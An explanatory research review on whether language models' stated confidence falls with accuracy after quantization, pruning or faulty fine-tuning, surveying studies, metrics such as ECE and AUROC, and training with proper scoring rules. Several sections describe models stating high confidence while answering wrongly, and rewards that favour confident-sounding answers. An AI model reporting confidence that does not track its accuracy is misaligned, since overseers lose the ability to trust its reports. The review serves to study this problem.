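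$$\text{loss} = 100 \times \frac{m_{\text{clean}} - m_{\text{corrupt}}}{|m_{\text{clean}}|}$$

On GSM8K, corrupting the reasoning shrank the margin in favour of the correct answer by between 61% and 97% in the three models tested. On PrOntoQA, a logic test about invented categories such as "wumpus" and "zumpus", the margin shrank by 21% in Llama-3.1-8B and 84% in DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B, but it grew by 52% in Gemma-2-9B, which had answered 99% of the questions correctly.

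The deletions complicate this result, because Gemma may have benefited from having less text to process rather than from the error. Either way, Gemma could reach its answers without the steps. The margin is also not a stated confidence. But for a model like this, a check on the written steps would examine something that didn't produce the answer. It could flag a flawed step when the answer was right, and miss damage to whatever did produce the answer.

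Even when a model needs the steps to reach an answer, it may ignore them afterwards. In *The Last Word Often Wins*, Garcia (2026) interrupted Qwen 2.5-3B after its first step of reasoning on GSM8K problems. The model could then give fewer than 4% of the answers it would eventually get right, so it was using the later steps. Garcia also gave models finished reasoning with correct steps and a wrong final line. Qwen 2.5-7B repeated the wrong answer 59% of the time, and did so every time when the line was worded more strongly. When Garcia moved the wrong answer to a heading above the question, the rate fell from 59% to 2%.

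When the steps were corrupted but the final line was correct, the models were right almost as often as with sound reasoning. Qwen 2.5-3B gave the right answer 95% of the time and Qwen3-8B 99%.

Garcia measured answers, not confidence, but a check on the answer also has to process finished text. If the check gives the final line as much weight as these models did, damaged steps will hardly affect it. That may be why confidence fell so little in the ReFIne test, which left the final answer in place. Larger models gave more weight to the steps. Phi-4, with 14 billion parameters, repeated the wrong line 30% of the time, and Qwen 2.5-32B only 1%. The ReFIne results don't follow this pattern, since scrambling lowered confidence less in the 8B model than in the 1.7B model on every test.

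### Why the check may fail along with the reasoning

A model's check on its answer depends on knowledge stored in the same weights that produced the answer. If damage removes a fact altogether, the model can neither recall it nor detect that a wrong answer conflicts with it. The check helps only when the damage makes a fact harder to produce but leaves enough of it for the model to recognise an error.

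The model also applies this check to text it wrote itself. Welch and colleagues had a vision-language model reason and answer repeatedly, with all its earlier attempts still in the conversation. After one round, its answer probability rose almost to certainty. Stated confidence may not respond in the same way, but a model that reviews its own reasoning may treat an earlier conclusion as evidence. Other text in the prompt can also interfere with the check. *Reasoning Shift* (2026) reports that the same partial reasoning received higher stated confidence, on average, when the prompt contained additional context.

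The confidence a model states when its check has nothing to work with may matter most. Low confidence would still protect the user, but high confidence would mean that stated confidence no longer tracks the quality of the reasoning, which overseers have reason to fear. When Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues blanked out the answer, Gemma 3 27B dropped to its lowest confidence rating. Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B stated high confidence when Seo and colleagues did something similar. The two methods differ, so the different results may not be due to the models.

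To find out which part has failed, researchers can have an intact model and a damaged copy rate each other's answers. If the intact model rates the damaged copy's answers as probably wrong but the copy rates them as probably right, the damage has affected the check.

### Which kinds of damage a check should survive

On this view, stated confidence should track accuracy best under light quantization, because spotting a wrong answer may require less precision than producing a right one. Confidence should then fall along with accuracy, mostly on the answers that changed. With only a few bits per weight, the check should deteriorate too, and confidence should no longer rank right answers above wrong ones.

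The effect of pruning should depend on what engineers remove. In Gemma 3 27B, information about confidence passed from the answer to the line break and then to the rating through attention, mostly in layers 22 to 36. Removing attention layers from this range could disable the check even in a model that still answers well. If engineers instead removed weights that store facts, the check would still run but would lack the knowledge it needs.

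Unfamiliar or poor inputs don't change the model's weights, so the check should still work. Confidence should fall when an input leads to visibly confused reasoning, but stay high when the model knows too little about the subject to recognise a mistake. If the check behaves like P(IK), the model's estimate of the probability that it knows the answer, it will be better at ranking answers by how likely they are to be correct than at setting the overall level of confidence.

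The checking view and the commitment view differ most clearly over faulty fine-tuning. On the commitment view, a model that has learned to give wrong answers reliably should also be confident in them. On the checking view, its stated confidence should fall if it has only picked up a habit of giving wrong answers and can still recognise them as wrong. If the training has overwritten the knowledge needed to recognise them, the check will miss the errors and confidence should stay high.

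## The view that training sets how confident a model sounds

On the training view, a model's stated confidence is largely a habit learned in *post-training*, the further training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. The model answers many practice questions, and the training tends to reward answers that sound confident. Later damage may remove facts or weaken reasoning, but it doesn't teach the model to sound less sure, so its stated confidence should stay about where post-training left it.

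The best argument for this view is that developers can change how confident a model sounds while hardly changing what it can do. In *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly*, Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026) trained an open model to state its confidence in its answers to factual questions. The expected calibration error of its stated confidence fell from 0.383 to 0.049, while its accuracy rose only from 34.5% to 35.8%. The training mainly affected the digit that gives the confidence and changed the wording of the model's reasoning little.

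If a model's stated confidence can change without a change in its ability, then its ability may also be able to fall without lowering its stated confidence. This doesn't strictly follow, but results from compression make it plausible. In Wang and Bagci's tests, compressed models lost facts but still wrote fluently, so a stock phrase such as "90% confident" should survive compression too.

### Before and after post-training

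*Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models* (Xiao, Hou and colleagues, 2025) reports that pretrained models usually have well-calibrated answer probabilities, but models trained further on human preferences usually don't. Xiao, Hou and colleagues trace this observation to OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4. In the preference-trained models they studied, the expected calibration error of answer probabilities on multiple-choice questions was between 0.142 and 0.201. Fine-tuning to restore calibration cut it to between 0.024 and 0.065.

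In an early study, *Just Ask for Calibration* (2023), Tian, Mitchell and colleagues found that the stated confidence of chat models trained on human feedback was usually better calibrated than their answer probabilities. Post-training can therefore harm the calibration of a model's answer probabilities more than that of its stated confidence.

### Why ordinary rewards favour confidence

Pretraining rewards a model for matching the frequencies in its data. Xie, Liu and Yao (2026), in *Know When You're Wrong*, argue that this promotes calibration and that reinforcement learning works against it. Suppose a model can't tell a group of questions apart, and answer A is right for 60% of them and answer B for the rest. Let *w* be the probability it gives to A. The pretraining loss, averaged over the group, is

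$$-\left[\,0.6 \log w + 0.4 \log (1-w)\,\right]$$

which is lowest at *w* = 0.6, the calibrated value. Supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to reproduce example answers, uses the same loss.

In reinforcement learning, the model tries out answers, and the training makes those that score well more likely. If a right answer earns one point and a wrong one nothing, the average reward is

$$0.6\,w + 0.4\,(1-w) = 0.4 + 0.2\,w$$

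which is highest at *w* = 1. The model does best by always choosing A, so its answer probability approaches 100% while its accuracy stays at 60%. The usual algorithms limit the size of each update, which slows this process without reversing it.

Training on preferences can have a similar effect. In direct preference optimization (DPO), a model learns from pairs of answers in which a judge preferred one. Training rewards the model for widening the gap in probability between the two answers, relative to where it started. Xiao and colleagues call the result *preference collapse*. If 70% of people prefer one answer, the model may end up favouring it far more than 70% of the time. They argue that this tendency spreads to multiple-choice questions, where the model puts most of its probability on one option whether or not it is right.

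These arguments concern answer probability, which explained little of the variation in stated confidence in the models Kumaran tested. Two other mechanisms affect what a model says more directly. One is grading that gives no credit for "I don't know", which Kalai and colleagues blamed for much confident error in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025). If a guess has a chance *q* of being right, it earns *q* points on average, and admitting ignorance earns none, so even a 5% guess pays. Suppose instead that a wrong answer costs *k* points. Guessing then pays only when

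$$q - k(1-q) > 0, \quad \text{that is,} \quad q > \frac{k}{1+k}$$

A model that loses one point for a wrong answer should answer only if it is more than 50% likely to be right. With a three-point penalty, it should answer only if it is more than 75% likely to be right.

The other mechanism involves *reward models*, which developers train to predict human ratings and then use to score answers automatically. In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (2024), Leng and colleagues found that reward models tend to give higher scores to responses that state high confidence, whatever the quality of the answer. Training on these scores encourages a model to state a high number every time. This mechanism is the most important one for the training view because it acts directly on stated confidence.

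### Three ways to train the same model

Xie and colleagues tested their argument by training copies of Qwen3-4B on the same data from seven tasks, using supervised fine-tuning, DPO, or GRPO, a widely used form of reinforcement learning. For the four classification tasks, they measured confidence as the probability the model assigned to its answer, rescaled over the permitted answers. For mathematics and trivia, they asked the model whether its answer was correct and measured the probability of "Yes" against "No". Neither measure is stated confidence. The table gives averages over the seven tasks.

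| Version of Qwen3-4B | Accuracy | AUROC | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before further training | 78.2% | 0.806 | 0.163 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 82.0% | 0.879 | 0.034 |
| GRPO | 80.6% | 0.809 | 0.135 |
| DPO | 81.3% | 0.785 | 0.117 |

Supervised fine-tuning clearly did best. The results don't show that reinforcement learning made calibration worse, although the paper's abstract says GRPO and DPO degraded the reliability of confidence. Expected calibration error (ECE) fell under both, and AUROC fell only under DPO. Qwen3-4B had also been through reinforcement learning before the experiment, so the first row doesn't show how the model behaved without it.

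Xie and colleagues attribute the lower ECE under GRPO and DPO to higher accuracy. If an overconfident model gets more answers right while its average confidence stays the same, the gap between confidence and accuracy shrinks. This explanation roughly fits GRPO, where accuracy rose by 2.4 points and ECE fell by 2.8. It fits DPO less well, where accuracy rose by 3.1 points and ECE fell by 4.6. If the explanation is right, confidence was decoupled from accuracy even though ECE improved, and a later loss of accuracy would widen the gap again.

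The supervised result supports a narrower claim than the paper makes. The training data included questions about whether the model's own answers were correct, so the model was trained directly to judge itself, and the tests used the same seven tasks. Fine-tuning on ordinary examples without such questions might not have helped nearly as much. The choice of examples also affected accuracy. On the school mathematics test GSM8K, accuracy fell from 92.5% to 83.1% after fine-tuning on the test's original solutions, but rose to 94.6% after fine-tuning on correct solutions the model had written itself.

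A trivia experiment in the same study shows that changing a system's threshold has little effect when the model's probabilities are concentrated near 0 and 1. The system looked up extra information whenever the probability of "Yes" was below the threshold. With the original model, raising the threshold from 0.1 to 0.9 increased the share of questions that triggered a lookup only from 25.0% to 30.6%, because fewer than 6% of the probabilities lay between those values. About 69% were 0.9 or higher, although the model got only 54% of the questions right. After supervised fine-tuning, the same change raised the share from 1.6% to 83.5%.

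The available findings on the newest commercial models concern faults related to miscalibration. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, quotes Anthropic's finding, from the system card (the safety report published with a model), that Claude Mythos 5.2 was "poorly calibrated with regard to novelty" in a biology exercise and overrated minor variations on existing work. Claude Fable 5.2 is the same model with stricter safeguards. This finding concerns how the model judges research ideas and doesn't measure how often its answers are right when it states 80% confidence. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) covers hallucinations, or made-up facts, in cases that users had flagged. Such errors would be evidence about calibration only if paired with the confidence the model stated for each answer.

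### Rewards that pay for honest confidence

If training can teach a model to sound confident regardless of its accuracy, it can also teach the model to report its chance of being right. This requires a *proper scoring rule*, which gives the best average score to an honest report. The best known is the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated confidence *p* and the outcome, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If the answer has a chance *q* of being right, the average penalty is

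$$q(1-p)^2 + (1-q)p^2 = (p-q)^2 + q(1-q)$$

The second term doesn't depend on what the model states, and the first is zero only when *p* = *q*.

Without the squaring, the score would reward overconfidence. If the model gained *p* points for a right answer and lost *p* for a wrong one, its average score would be (2*q* − 1)*p*, and it would score best by claiming 100% confidence whenever it was more likely right than wrong.

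Guo and colleagues used a version that also rewards good answers. A right answer earned 2*p* − *p*² and a wrong one −*p*², so the average reward was

$$2pq - p^2 = q^2 - (p-q)^2$$

An honest model earns *q*², so it gains by getting more answers right as well as by reporting its confidence accurately. A plain Brier score lacks this incentive, because it gives a perfect mark to a model that is always wrong and always states 0% confidence.

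Training with this reward cut the share of wrong answers given with more than 70% confidence from about 89% to about 4%. On five question sets, the method reached an ECE of 0.036, compared with 0.357 for the original model and at least 0.20 for two supervised methods that taught the model to reproduce target confidence values. The supervised methods also lowered accuracy slightly. Reinforcement learning gave better calibration than supervised training here, the opposite of what Xie and colleagues found. Calibration therefore seems to depend more on what is scored during training than on whether the training is supervised or uses rewards.

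A second experiment shows how directly rewards can set a model's readiness to express doubt. Guo and colleagues trained the model to write a marker in its reasoning whenever it was uncertain. A right answer earned 5 points without the marker and 3.5 with it, while a wrong answer earned −2 without and 0 with. Assuming the marker doesn't change the answer, using it pays when

$$3.5\,q > 5\,q - 2(1-q), \quad \text{that is,} \quad q < \tfrac{4}{7} \approx 57\%$$

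If the penalty for an unmarked error were 5 points instead of 2, the cut-off would rise to about 77%. A model with the same knowledge would then have reason to express doubt far more often. In the experiment, the share of wrong answers accompanied by a marker rose from 38% to 59% across six question sets. Accuracy also rose, from 17.7% to 28.5%, perhaps partly because the trained model nearly always finished with an answer in the required form, while the original did so only 59% of the time.

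Li, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *ConfTuner*, apply the Brier score without reinforcement learning. Their method takes the probability $w_i$ that the model gives to each possible confidence token, from 0 to *N* (usually 100), and computes

$$\text{loss} = \sum_{i=0}^{N} w_i \left(y - \frac{i}{N}\right)^2$$

where *y* is 1 if the answer was right and 0 if it was wrong. This is the average Brier penalty over all the numbers the model might state. Because the loss is a weighted average, the model minimises it by putting all its weight on the number with the lowest expected penalty, which is the one closest to its true chance of being right. The method needs only a label for whether each answer was correct, and no one has to supply the "right" confidence.

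They trained three models on HotpotQA, a set of questions that each require several facts. They then measured the expected calibration error (ECE) of the models' stated confidence on HotpotQA and on four other question sets, which covered trivia, mathematics, implicit reasoning and common misconceptions.

| Model | HotpotQA, before → after | Average of the other four, before → after |
|---|---|---|
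| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.480 → 0.041 | 0.226 → 0.125 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.631 → 0.421 | 0.315 → 0.254 |
| Ministral-8B | 0.677 → 0.103 | 0.380 → 0.210 |

Calibration improved on the other four sets too, but by less in every model. Qwen2.5-7B hardly improved on mathematics, where its ECE stayed at 0.13. The training did more than lower the models' stated confidence, which might alone have produced some of these gains, since all three began overconfident. The trained models were also better than the originals at giving right answers higher confidence than wrong ones, even when asked to choose between "high", "medium" and "low", a format they had not practised.

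### What a trained habit does after damage

Even if a model is well calibrated after this training, its stated confidence may not fall when the model later gets worse. The tests by Guo and colleagues and by Li and colleagues described here changed the questions but not the trained weights, so they can't show whether the calibration would survive quantization, pruning or further fine-tuning.

ConfTuner trains a model to state the chance that it will answer a given question correctly. A model can estimate this by assessing its answer, or by recognising the type of question and stating how often it got such questions right in training. Both methods may score well while the model is intact, so the scoring rule may not distinguish between them. After damage, a model that assesses its answers could still lower its confidence, while one that relies on the type of question would still state its accuracy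 from before the damage.

Suppose half the questions are easy and half are hard, and the model gets 90% of the easy ones and 40% of the hard ones right. It has learned to state those figures as its confidence, so its ECE is zero, and its AUROC is 0.77. Damage then cuts its accuracy to 60% and 20%, but it still distinguishes easy questions from hard ones and states the same two numbers. ECE rises to 0.25, while AUROC falls only to 0.71. The model's confidence is still higher on the answers that are more likely to be right, but it hasn't fallen with the model's accuracy.

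Guo and colleagues' examination of their model's internals suggests that it learned more than which confidence level to state for each type of question. Before training, the model's final layers favoured high confidence digits for both right and wrong answers. Afterwards, they favoured low digits for many of the wrong answers, although the model's internal representations had changed very little. Guo and colleagues conclude that the model already had information about its reliability and that training taught it to express it. Some of that information may still be about the question's difficulty, which damage to the model wouldn't change.

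Habit alone also can't explain why stated confidence fell when researchers scrambled the reasoning in the ReFIne experiments. The more plausible version of the view is that training sets a model's usual stated confidence and how far it departs from that level, while something else, perhaps a check on the answer, determines which answers get lower numbers. A model trained to state confidence between 85% and 95% could then detect a serious error and still lower its stated confidence by only ten points.

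On this version of the view, quantization and pruning should barely change average stated confidence until the damage is severe enough to disrupt the model's learned way of expressing confidence. The model should answer unfamiliar inputs with the confidence it learned for the familiar questions they most resemble. Faulty fine-tuning, however, can change how the model expresses confidence as well as what it answers. Fine-tuning on wrong answers written in a confident style should keep stated confidence high, while fine-tuning on hesitant examples should lower it, even if both reduce accuracy equally.

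One could test this view by training two copies of a model, one with ordinary post-training rewards and one with a proper scoring rule, and then compressing both until they lose the same amount of accuracy. If training fixes the level of confidence, each copy's average stated confidence should stay roughly the same. If confidence instead follows the model's current ability, both averages should fall. A fall in only the second copy would mean that scoring-rule training had taught it to use evidence about its own answers, and that this evidence was still available after compression.

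## The view that measurement creates much of the gap

The measurement view blames much of the reported gap on how researchers ask for confidence, mark answers, and choose questions and scores.

A flawed measurement doesn't always create a false sign of decoupling. If a prompt adds 20 points to a model's stated confidence both before and after damage, the 20 points cancel out. Let *G* be the true gap between confidence and accuracy, and *m* the measurement error. The measured change is

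$$(G_{\text{after}} + m_{\text{after}}) - (G_{\text{before}} + m_{\text{before}}) = \Delta G + (m_{\text{after}} - m_{\text{before}})$$

so the view needs errors that change along with the model, or that differ between the studies someone is comparing.

### A collapse in accuracy that never happened

Karmakar and Chatterjee (2026), in *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses*, report an error of this kind in their own tests. Five open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters answered 71% to 90% of a set of science questions correctly under ordinary prompts. When the prompt asked them to reason first, their accuracy seemed to fall to between 10% and 20%. The scoring program looked for the answer letter only at the start of the reply or of its last line, and the models often put it elsewhere. Changing only the scoring program removed most of the apparent fall. If the models had also stated high confidence,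 their confidence would have seemed severely decoupled from their accuracy.

Damage could cause the same error by changing how a model writes. In *Do LLMs Know What They Know?*, Cacioli (2026) tested four open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters on factual questions, using a scoring program that often missed right answers inside longer sentences. It missed 53% of the answers that human markers judged right for one model, and 26% for another. Correcting the scoring raised Mistral's measured accuracy by 13 points and undid an earlier finding that the less accurate models had more informative answer probabilities. If compression made a model wordier, a program like this would report a loss of accuracy that hadn't occurred.

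### Three ways of asking

*Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (Ghosh, Kumar and Garg, 2026) tested three ways of measuring confidence on five Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. The models gave a number from 0 to 100, chose one of five labels from "certain" to "no idea", or decided whether to answer or pass. When they could pass, a right answer earned one point, a wrong answer lost two, and a pass scored zero. The questions covered facts and mathematics.

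If the three methods measured the same thing, they should rank the questions similarly. The researchers had set a minimum rank correlation of 0.60 in advance. The correlations were 0.126 between numbers and labels, −0.069 between numbers and the decision to answer, and 0.247 between labels and that decision.

These correlations are low partly because the numbers hardly varied. Of 15,000 numeric replies, 13,121 were 90 or higher. But this doesn't explain why the models passed on 26.8% of the questions for which they had stated at least 90. Under the scoring rule, answering has a higher expected score than passing whenever the chance of being right is above two-thirds, so a model that acted on its stated confidence would have answered all of these questions. A researcher could therefore find the same model confident or hesitant, depending on whether they measured its stated confidence or its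 choice to answer.

The way a model is asked for its confidence can even make its answers less accurate. In *Verbal Confidence Saturation in 3–9B Open-Weight Instruction-Tuned LLMs*, Cacioli (2026) asked seven open models 524 trivia questions. Most of them got between 59% and 76% right when asked to give their confidence as a number, but five of the seven got fewer than 5% right when asked to pick one of ten confidence labels.

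### Changing the prompt around a fixed answer

Comparisons between stated confidence and answer probability also depend on method. Kim and Kang took answers from five open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters on four sets of questions. They kept each answer, its stated confidence and its right-or-wrong label fixed, and changed only the prompt used to compute the answer's probability. The average probability was 15% with a prompt containing only the question, and 73% with the prompt that also asked for confidence.

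The difference in ECE between stated confidence and answer probability averaged 0.304 under the plain prompt, and switching prompts changed it by 0.287. The switch reversed which signal was better in 8 of the 20 combinations of model and question set when measured by ECE, and also in 8 when measured by AUROC.

Requiring an exact match with the reference answer lowered measured accuracy by about 11 points. Under the plain prompt, answer probability was mostly below accuracy and stated confidence above it, so stricter marking made answer probability look better calibrated and stated confidence look worse, without changing either.

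If researchers used different prompts before and after damaging a model, their results would be weak evidence that answer probability survives damage better than stated confidence. The problem is smaller for multiple-choice questions, which many compression studies use. Switching prompts on these questions changed the ECE difference by no more than 0.057 in four of the five models, and it never changed which signal had the better AUROC.

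### Answers bunched at the top of the scale

No score can recover distinctions that a model's replies don't contain. In Cacioli's trivia test, an average of 91.7% of the stated confidence numbers were 95 or higher. Their AUROC was between 0.53 and 0.68, and depended on the few lower numbers.

The limit is easy to work out. Let *v* be the share of wrong answers that get the highest value the model uses. At best, a right answer ties with one of these, and a tie counts as half, so

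$$\text{AUROC} \le (1 - v) + \tfrac{1}{2}v = 1 - \tfrac{v}{2}$$

If a model gives 90% of its wrong answers the highest confidence value it uses, the AUROC of its stated confidence can't exceed 0.55, however well it distinguishes right from wrong internally. Bunching answers at a few confidence values could also hide a real fall in confidence. If degraded reasoning lowers a model's internal estimate from 97% to 93%, but the model states both as "95%", its average stated confidence stays the same.

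Large models also bunch their stated confidence at a few values. In *Beyond 0–100*, Dai and Wang (2026) tested six models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Each model's three most common confidence values made up between 78% and 92% of its replies. Gemini 3.1 Pro stated 100% on 68% of the questions but got only 79% of those right. The AUROC of stated confidence was still between 0.74 and 0.88 for all six, so a few distinct values can carry useful information.

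A model that states only a few distinct confidence values leaves an overseer few places to set a threshold. In *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification*, Merdjanovska, Zaidan and Rücklé (2026) had Qwen3-32B judge whether film reviews were positive or negative. The model used only eight confidence values, and it stated exactly 95% in more than half of its replies. Rejecting the least confident 23.6% of answers left the rest 97.9% accurate. Reaching 98% accuracy meant rejecting 39.7%, because the model's confidence values allowed no cutoff between those two rejection rates.

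Researchers often summarise such results by the area under a curve of accuracy against the share of answers rejected. If they join the points with straight lines, they credit the model with thresholds that don't exist. Replacing the lines with steps moved one method, agreement among four sampled answers, from first to last among the five that Merdjanovska and colleagues compared.

### Scores that disagree

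The choice of score can reverse a result even when the answers are the same. Wang, Luo and colleagues report that three methods of training models to state calibrated confidence cut expected calibration error (ECE) from about 0.25 to 0.08–0.14, but also lowered AUROC from 0.71–0.74 to 0.64–0.68. Stated confidence was closer to accuracy on average, but it was less useful for telling correct answers from incorrect ones.

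Ghosh and colleagues found a similar conflict on 842 questions for which they had several measures of confidence. They converted the five labels to probabilities and compared them with agreement among ten sampled answers. The labels had the lower ECE, 0.037 against 0.070. The researchers also calculated *resolution*, which measures how far accuracy varies between groups of answers with different confidence:

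$$\text{resolution} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl(\text{acc}(B_m) - a\bigr)^2$$

where *a* is accuracy on all the questions. It was 0.032 for the labels and 0.064 for agreement. The labels had a low ECE because they stayed close to the models' overall accuracy of 28%.

A measure from psychology, the *M-ratio*, can go wrong in another way. It compares two sensitivities:

$$M = \frac{\text{meta-}d'}{d'}$$

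*d′* measures how well someone tells two alternatives apart, such as a faint tone and silence. Meta-*d′* is the *d′* that would account for how well their confidence separates right answers from wrong ones if it used all the information available. A meta-*d′*/*d′* ratio of 1 means that their confidence did use all of that information.

Cacioli cites his earlier experiment, in which AUROC was robust to quantization. He gave the same 3,000 questions to Llama-3-8B-Instruct with 16-bit weights and to a copy with about 5 bits per weight, and measured confidence by answer probability. He then ranked four subject areas by how well confidence worked in each. The two versions had the same ranking when he used AUROC, but their rankings had a correlation of zero when he used M-ratio. The M-ratio for arts and literature fell from 1.54, the best of the four, to 0.61, the worst, while geography's rose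 from 0.80 to 1.21. A researcher who looked only at M-ratio would conclude that quantization had made the model's confidence work much worse in arts and literature and better in geography.

The cause was dividing by *d′*, which quantization had shifted by different amounts in different subjects. If meta-*d′* stays at 0.40, the ratio of meta-*d′* to *d′* is 0.80 when *d′* is 0.50 and 1.33 when *d′* is 0.30. The ratio is unstable when *d′* is small, and in science *d′* was only 0.46 before quantization and 0.37 after.

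The experiment tested one model at one level of quantization and measured answer probability, so it can't show how stated confidence would behave. The matching order of subjects by AUROC isn't strong evidence of stability either, because four subjects have only 24 possible orders, and the order could stay the same even if AUROC fell in all four.

A more basic objection to the M-ratio concerns open-ended questions, which don't ask for a choice between two alternatives. In *Do LLMs Know What They Know?*, Cacioli abandoned the ratio for these questions because researchers have to calculate both sensitivities from the same table of confidence and correctness, which forces the ratio close to 1. The remaining variation mostly reflects how widely confidence is spread among right and wrong answers. *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know* (2026) also limits meta-*d′* to two-option tasks,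 though *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI* (2026) recommends it for AI systems where possible. The objection weakens Dai and Wang's advice to ask for confidence from 0 to 20 instead of 0 to 100, because they based that advice on M-ratios, including some from open-ended mathematics problems.

### Harder questions or weaker confidence

More questions are hard for a damaged model, and any model's confidence may separate right answers from wrong ones poorly when questions are hard. Grimbly (2026), in *Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence*, gave seven open models of 7 to 32 billion parameters the same multiple-choice questions in English and 16 African languages. The AUROC of answer probability was 0.82 in English and 0.60 in the African languages, where accuracy was about half as high.

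The difference between English and the African languages remained when Grimbly discarded right English answers at random until the accuracies matched, so lower accuracy alone didn't explain it. It almost disappeared when he instead kept only the hardest English questions. But when he compared questions of equal difficulty in English, between 54% and 91% of it remained, depending on the method. The models still got fewer of these questions right in the African languages, so he couldn't tell whether their confidence was weaker or the questions were harder for them. Stated confidence showed a similar pattern, with an AUROC of 0.71 in English and 0.54 in the African languages.

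A fall in AUROC after quantization or pruning has the same two possible explanations. Either is a problem for someone deciding which answers to check. Even with the best threshold chosen in hindsight, a model could answer only 7.6% of the African-language questions without exceeding its English error rate. Recalibrating answer probability cut ECE from 0.43 to about 0.05 but left that share almost unchanged.

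### What better measurement can't fix

Better measurement can change the size of a gap, and sometimes its direction, but an overseer who sees only "95%" has to act on that number. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense point out that users rely on what a model says and how it behaves, while token probabilities matter mainly for research, training and automated systems.

Some improvements also need information the overseer may not have. Merdjanovska and colleagues weighted each possible digit of the confidence number by its probability, which produced hundreds of distinct values instead of eight. The film-review system then had to reject 28.1% of answers to reach 98% accuracy, down from 39.7%. But many commercial services don't provide these probabilities.

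Some gaps are also too large for the prompt to explain. On MMLU-Pro, a hard test with ten options per question, the five main models that Karmakar and Chatterjee tested got between 16% and 29% right, and their stated confidence was 60 to 78 points higher than their accuracy. Stated confidence was still too high in all five when they were asked for a percentage instead of a decimal. On easier tests, it was often no worse calibrated than answer probability.

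The measurement view therefore explains disagreements between studies more convincingly than it explains why some models keep stating high confidence while getting most answers wrong. It is most useful to overseers who can change the prompt, since they can test several ways of asking for confidence and keep the most informative one. They would have to test again after any change to the model or the prompt.

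### What a fair test needs

A fair test of whether damage lowers confidence would meet these conditions:

- Both versions of the model answer the same questions, including enough hard ones for the intact version to make mistakes.
- The prompt and sampling settings stay the same before and after the damage. The researchers then repeat the test with at least one other way of asking.
- The researchers record stated confidence and answer probability for the answer the model gave, and compute the probability under the prompt that produced it.
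- People check a sample of the automatic marking for both versions, in case the damage has changed how the model writes its answers.
- Replies without a readable confidence number count in the results. Ferdous (2026), in *Bigger or Cheaper?*, found that quantizing a small vision-language model cut the share of readable numbers from 99% to 64%, while the AUROC of those that remained rose slightly. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) also reports more unreadable replies when researchers disturbed a model's internal activations more strongly.
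- The results include average confidence, ECE, AUROC and the share of replies at each value, with a margin of error for each change.

It would also help to look separately at the questions that the model answered correctly before its reasoning was degraded and incorrectly afterward. If stated confidence falls more on those questions than on the ones the model still gets right, it gives some warning of the new errors.

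## What happens to confidence when a model is quantized or pruned

Wang and Bagci ran the widest test of compressed models, varying the kind and severity of damage to eight models across more than 1,100 conditions. They used two pruning methods, Wanda and SparseGPT, and the quantization method GPTQ. They also damaged the models at random by adding noise to the weights or by deleting weights, neurons or layers. The models' errors stayed fluent, and their confidence fell more slowly than their accuracy.

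Confidence here is answer probability, meaning the largest probability among a question's two to five candidate answers, after rescaling. No model stated its confidence. The analysis was not planned in advance, and the published confidence curve covers only Qwen2.5-7B with noise added to its weights. The curve shows the direction of the effect, but not how far confidence lags behind accuracy under each compression method.

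### Few visible signs of damage

The format of a damaged model's reply is an unreliable guide to whether its answer is correct. When Wang and Bagci asked for a bare answer, only 0.2% of the errors at intermediate damage broke the requested format, so wrong facts usually came in clean replies. When they asked the models to write each answer twice, separated by a comma, 83% of the errors broke the format, but 79% of those replies still contained the right answer.

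They also tested three warning signs that need no answer key. One was how much more often the model broke the write-it-twice format. Another was how much less probable it found a fixed passage of text, and the last was how far its predictions on that passage had moved from the intact model's. For each sign, they fitted a curve on seven models that converted the sign into an estimated loss of ability, then used it to predict the losses *y* in the eighth. They scored the predictions *ŷ* with

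$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_i (y_i - \hat{y}_i)^2}{\sum_i (y_i - \bar{y})^2}$$

where *ȳ* is the average loss. A score of 1 is perfect, and 0 is no better than predicting the average every time.

The format sign scored 0.383, below the 0.5 that Wang and Bagci had required for it. The text probability scored −0.880 and the change in predictions −0.153. Predictions from the text probability had a total squared error almost twice that of always predicting the average. Presumably the same rise in a sign went with a small loss in one model and a large loss in another. This test was preregistered, unlike the confidence analysis, but it didn't include confidence, so it doesn't rule out confidence as a warning sign.

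### Qwen3 at 16, 4 and 3 bits

Khan, L and Misri (2026), in *Bits or permutations?*, measured how answer probability changes as the weights of a model lose precision. They gave Qwen3-0.6B and Qwen3-1.7B 1,200 multiple-choice questions from four tests of science, general knowledge and common sense, with no chance to reason first. Their quantizer is the simplest kind. It splits the weights into groups of 64 and rounds each weight *w* to the nearest multiple of a step *s*, which depends on the largest weight in the group and the number of bits *b*:

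$$s = \frac{\max |w|}{2^{\,b-1} - 1}, \qquad \hat{w} = s \cdot \text{round}(w / s)$$

This leaves each weight in a group with 15 possible values at 4 bits and 7 at 3 bits. At 3 bits, 35% of the weights become zero.

Confidence is again the largest rescaled probability, here among the letters A to D. The table gives the results for Qwen3-0.6B.

| Weights | Average confidence | Accuracy | AUROC | Unscaled probability on the four letters | Most common answer |
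|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit | 0.68 | 0.49 | 0.69 | 79% | D (40%) |
| 4-bit | 0.68 | 0.35 | 0.56 | 57% | A (78%) |
| 3-bit | 0.77 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 35% | A (87%) |

At 4 bits, the model lost 14 points of accuracy, but its average confidence did not change. At 3 bits, it was guessing, and its average confidence was nine points higher than before quantization. Confidence could have fallen with accuracy, since a model with no preference among the four letters would have a confidence of 25%, the same as its accuracy. Confidence also no longer tended to be higher for right answers than for wrong ones, so a stricter confidence threshold would not have helped.

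Qwen3-1.7B, by contrast, became less confident when heavily quantized. At 4 bits, its accuracy fell from 0.67 to 0.62 and its confidence from 0.91 to 0.90. At 3 bits, accuracy fell to 0.27 and confidence to 0.62, still 35 points above its accuracy, and its AUROC was also 0.50.

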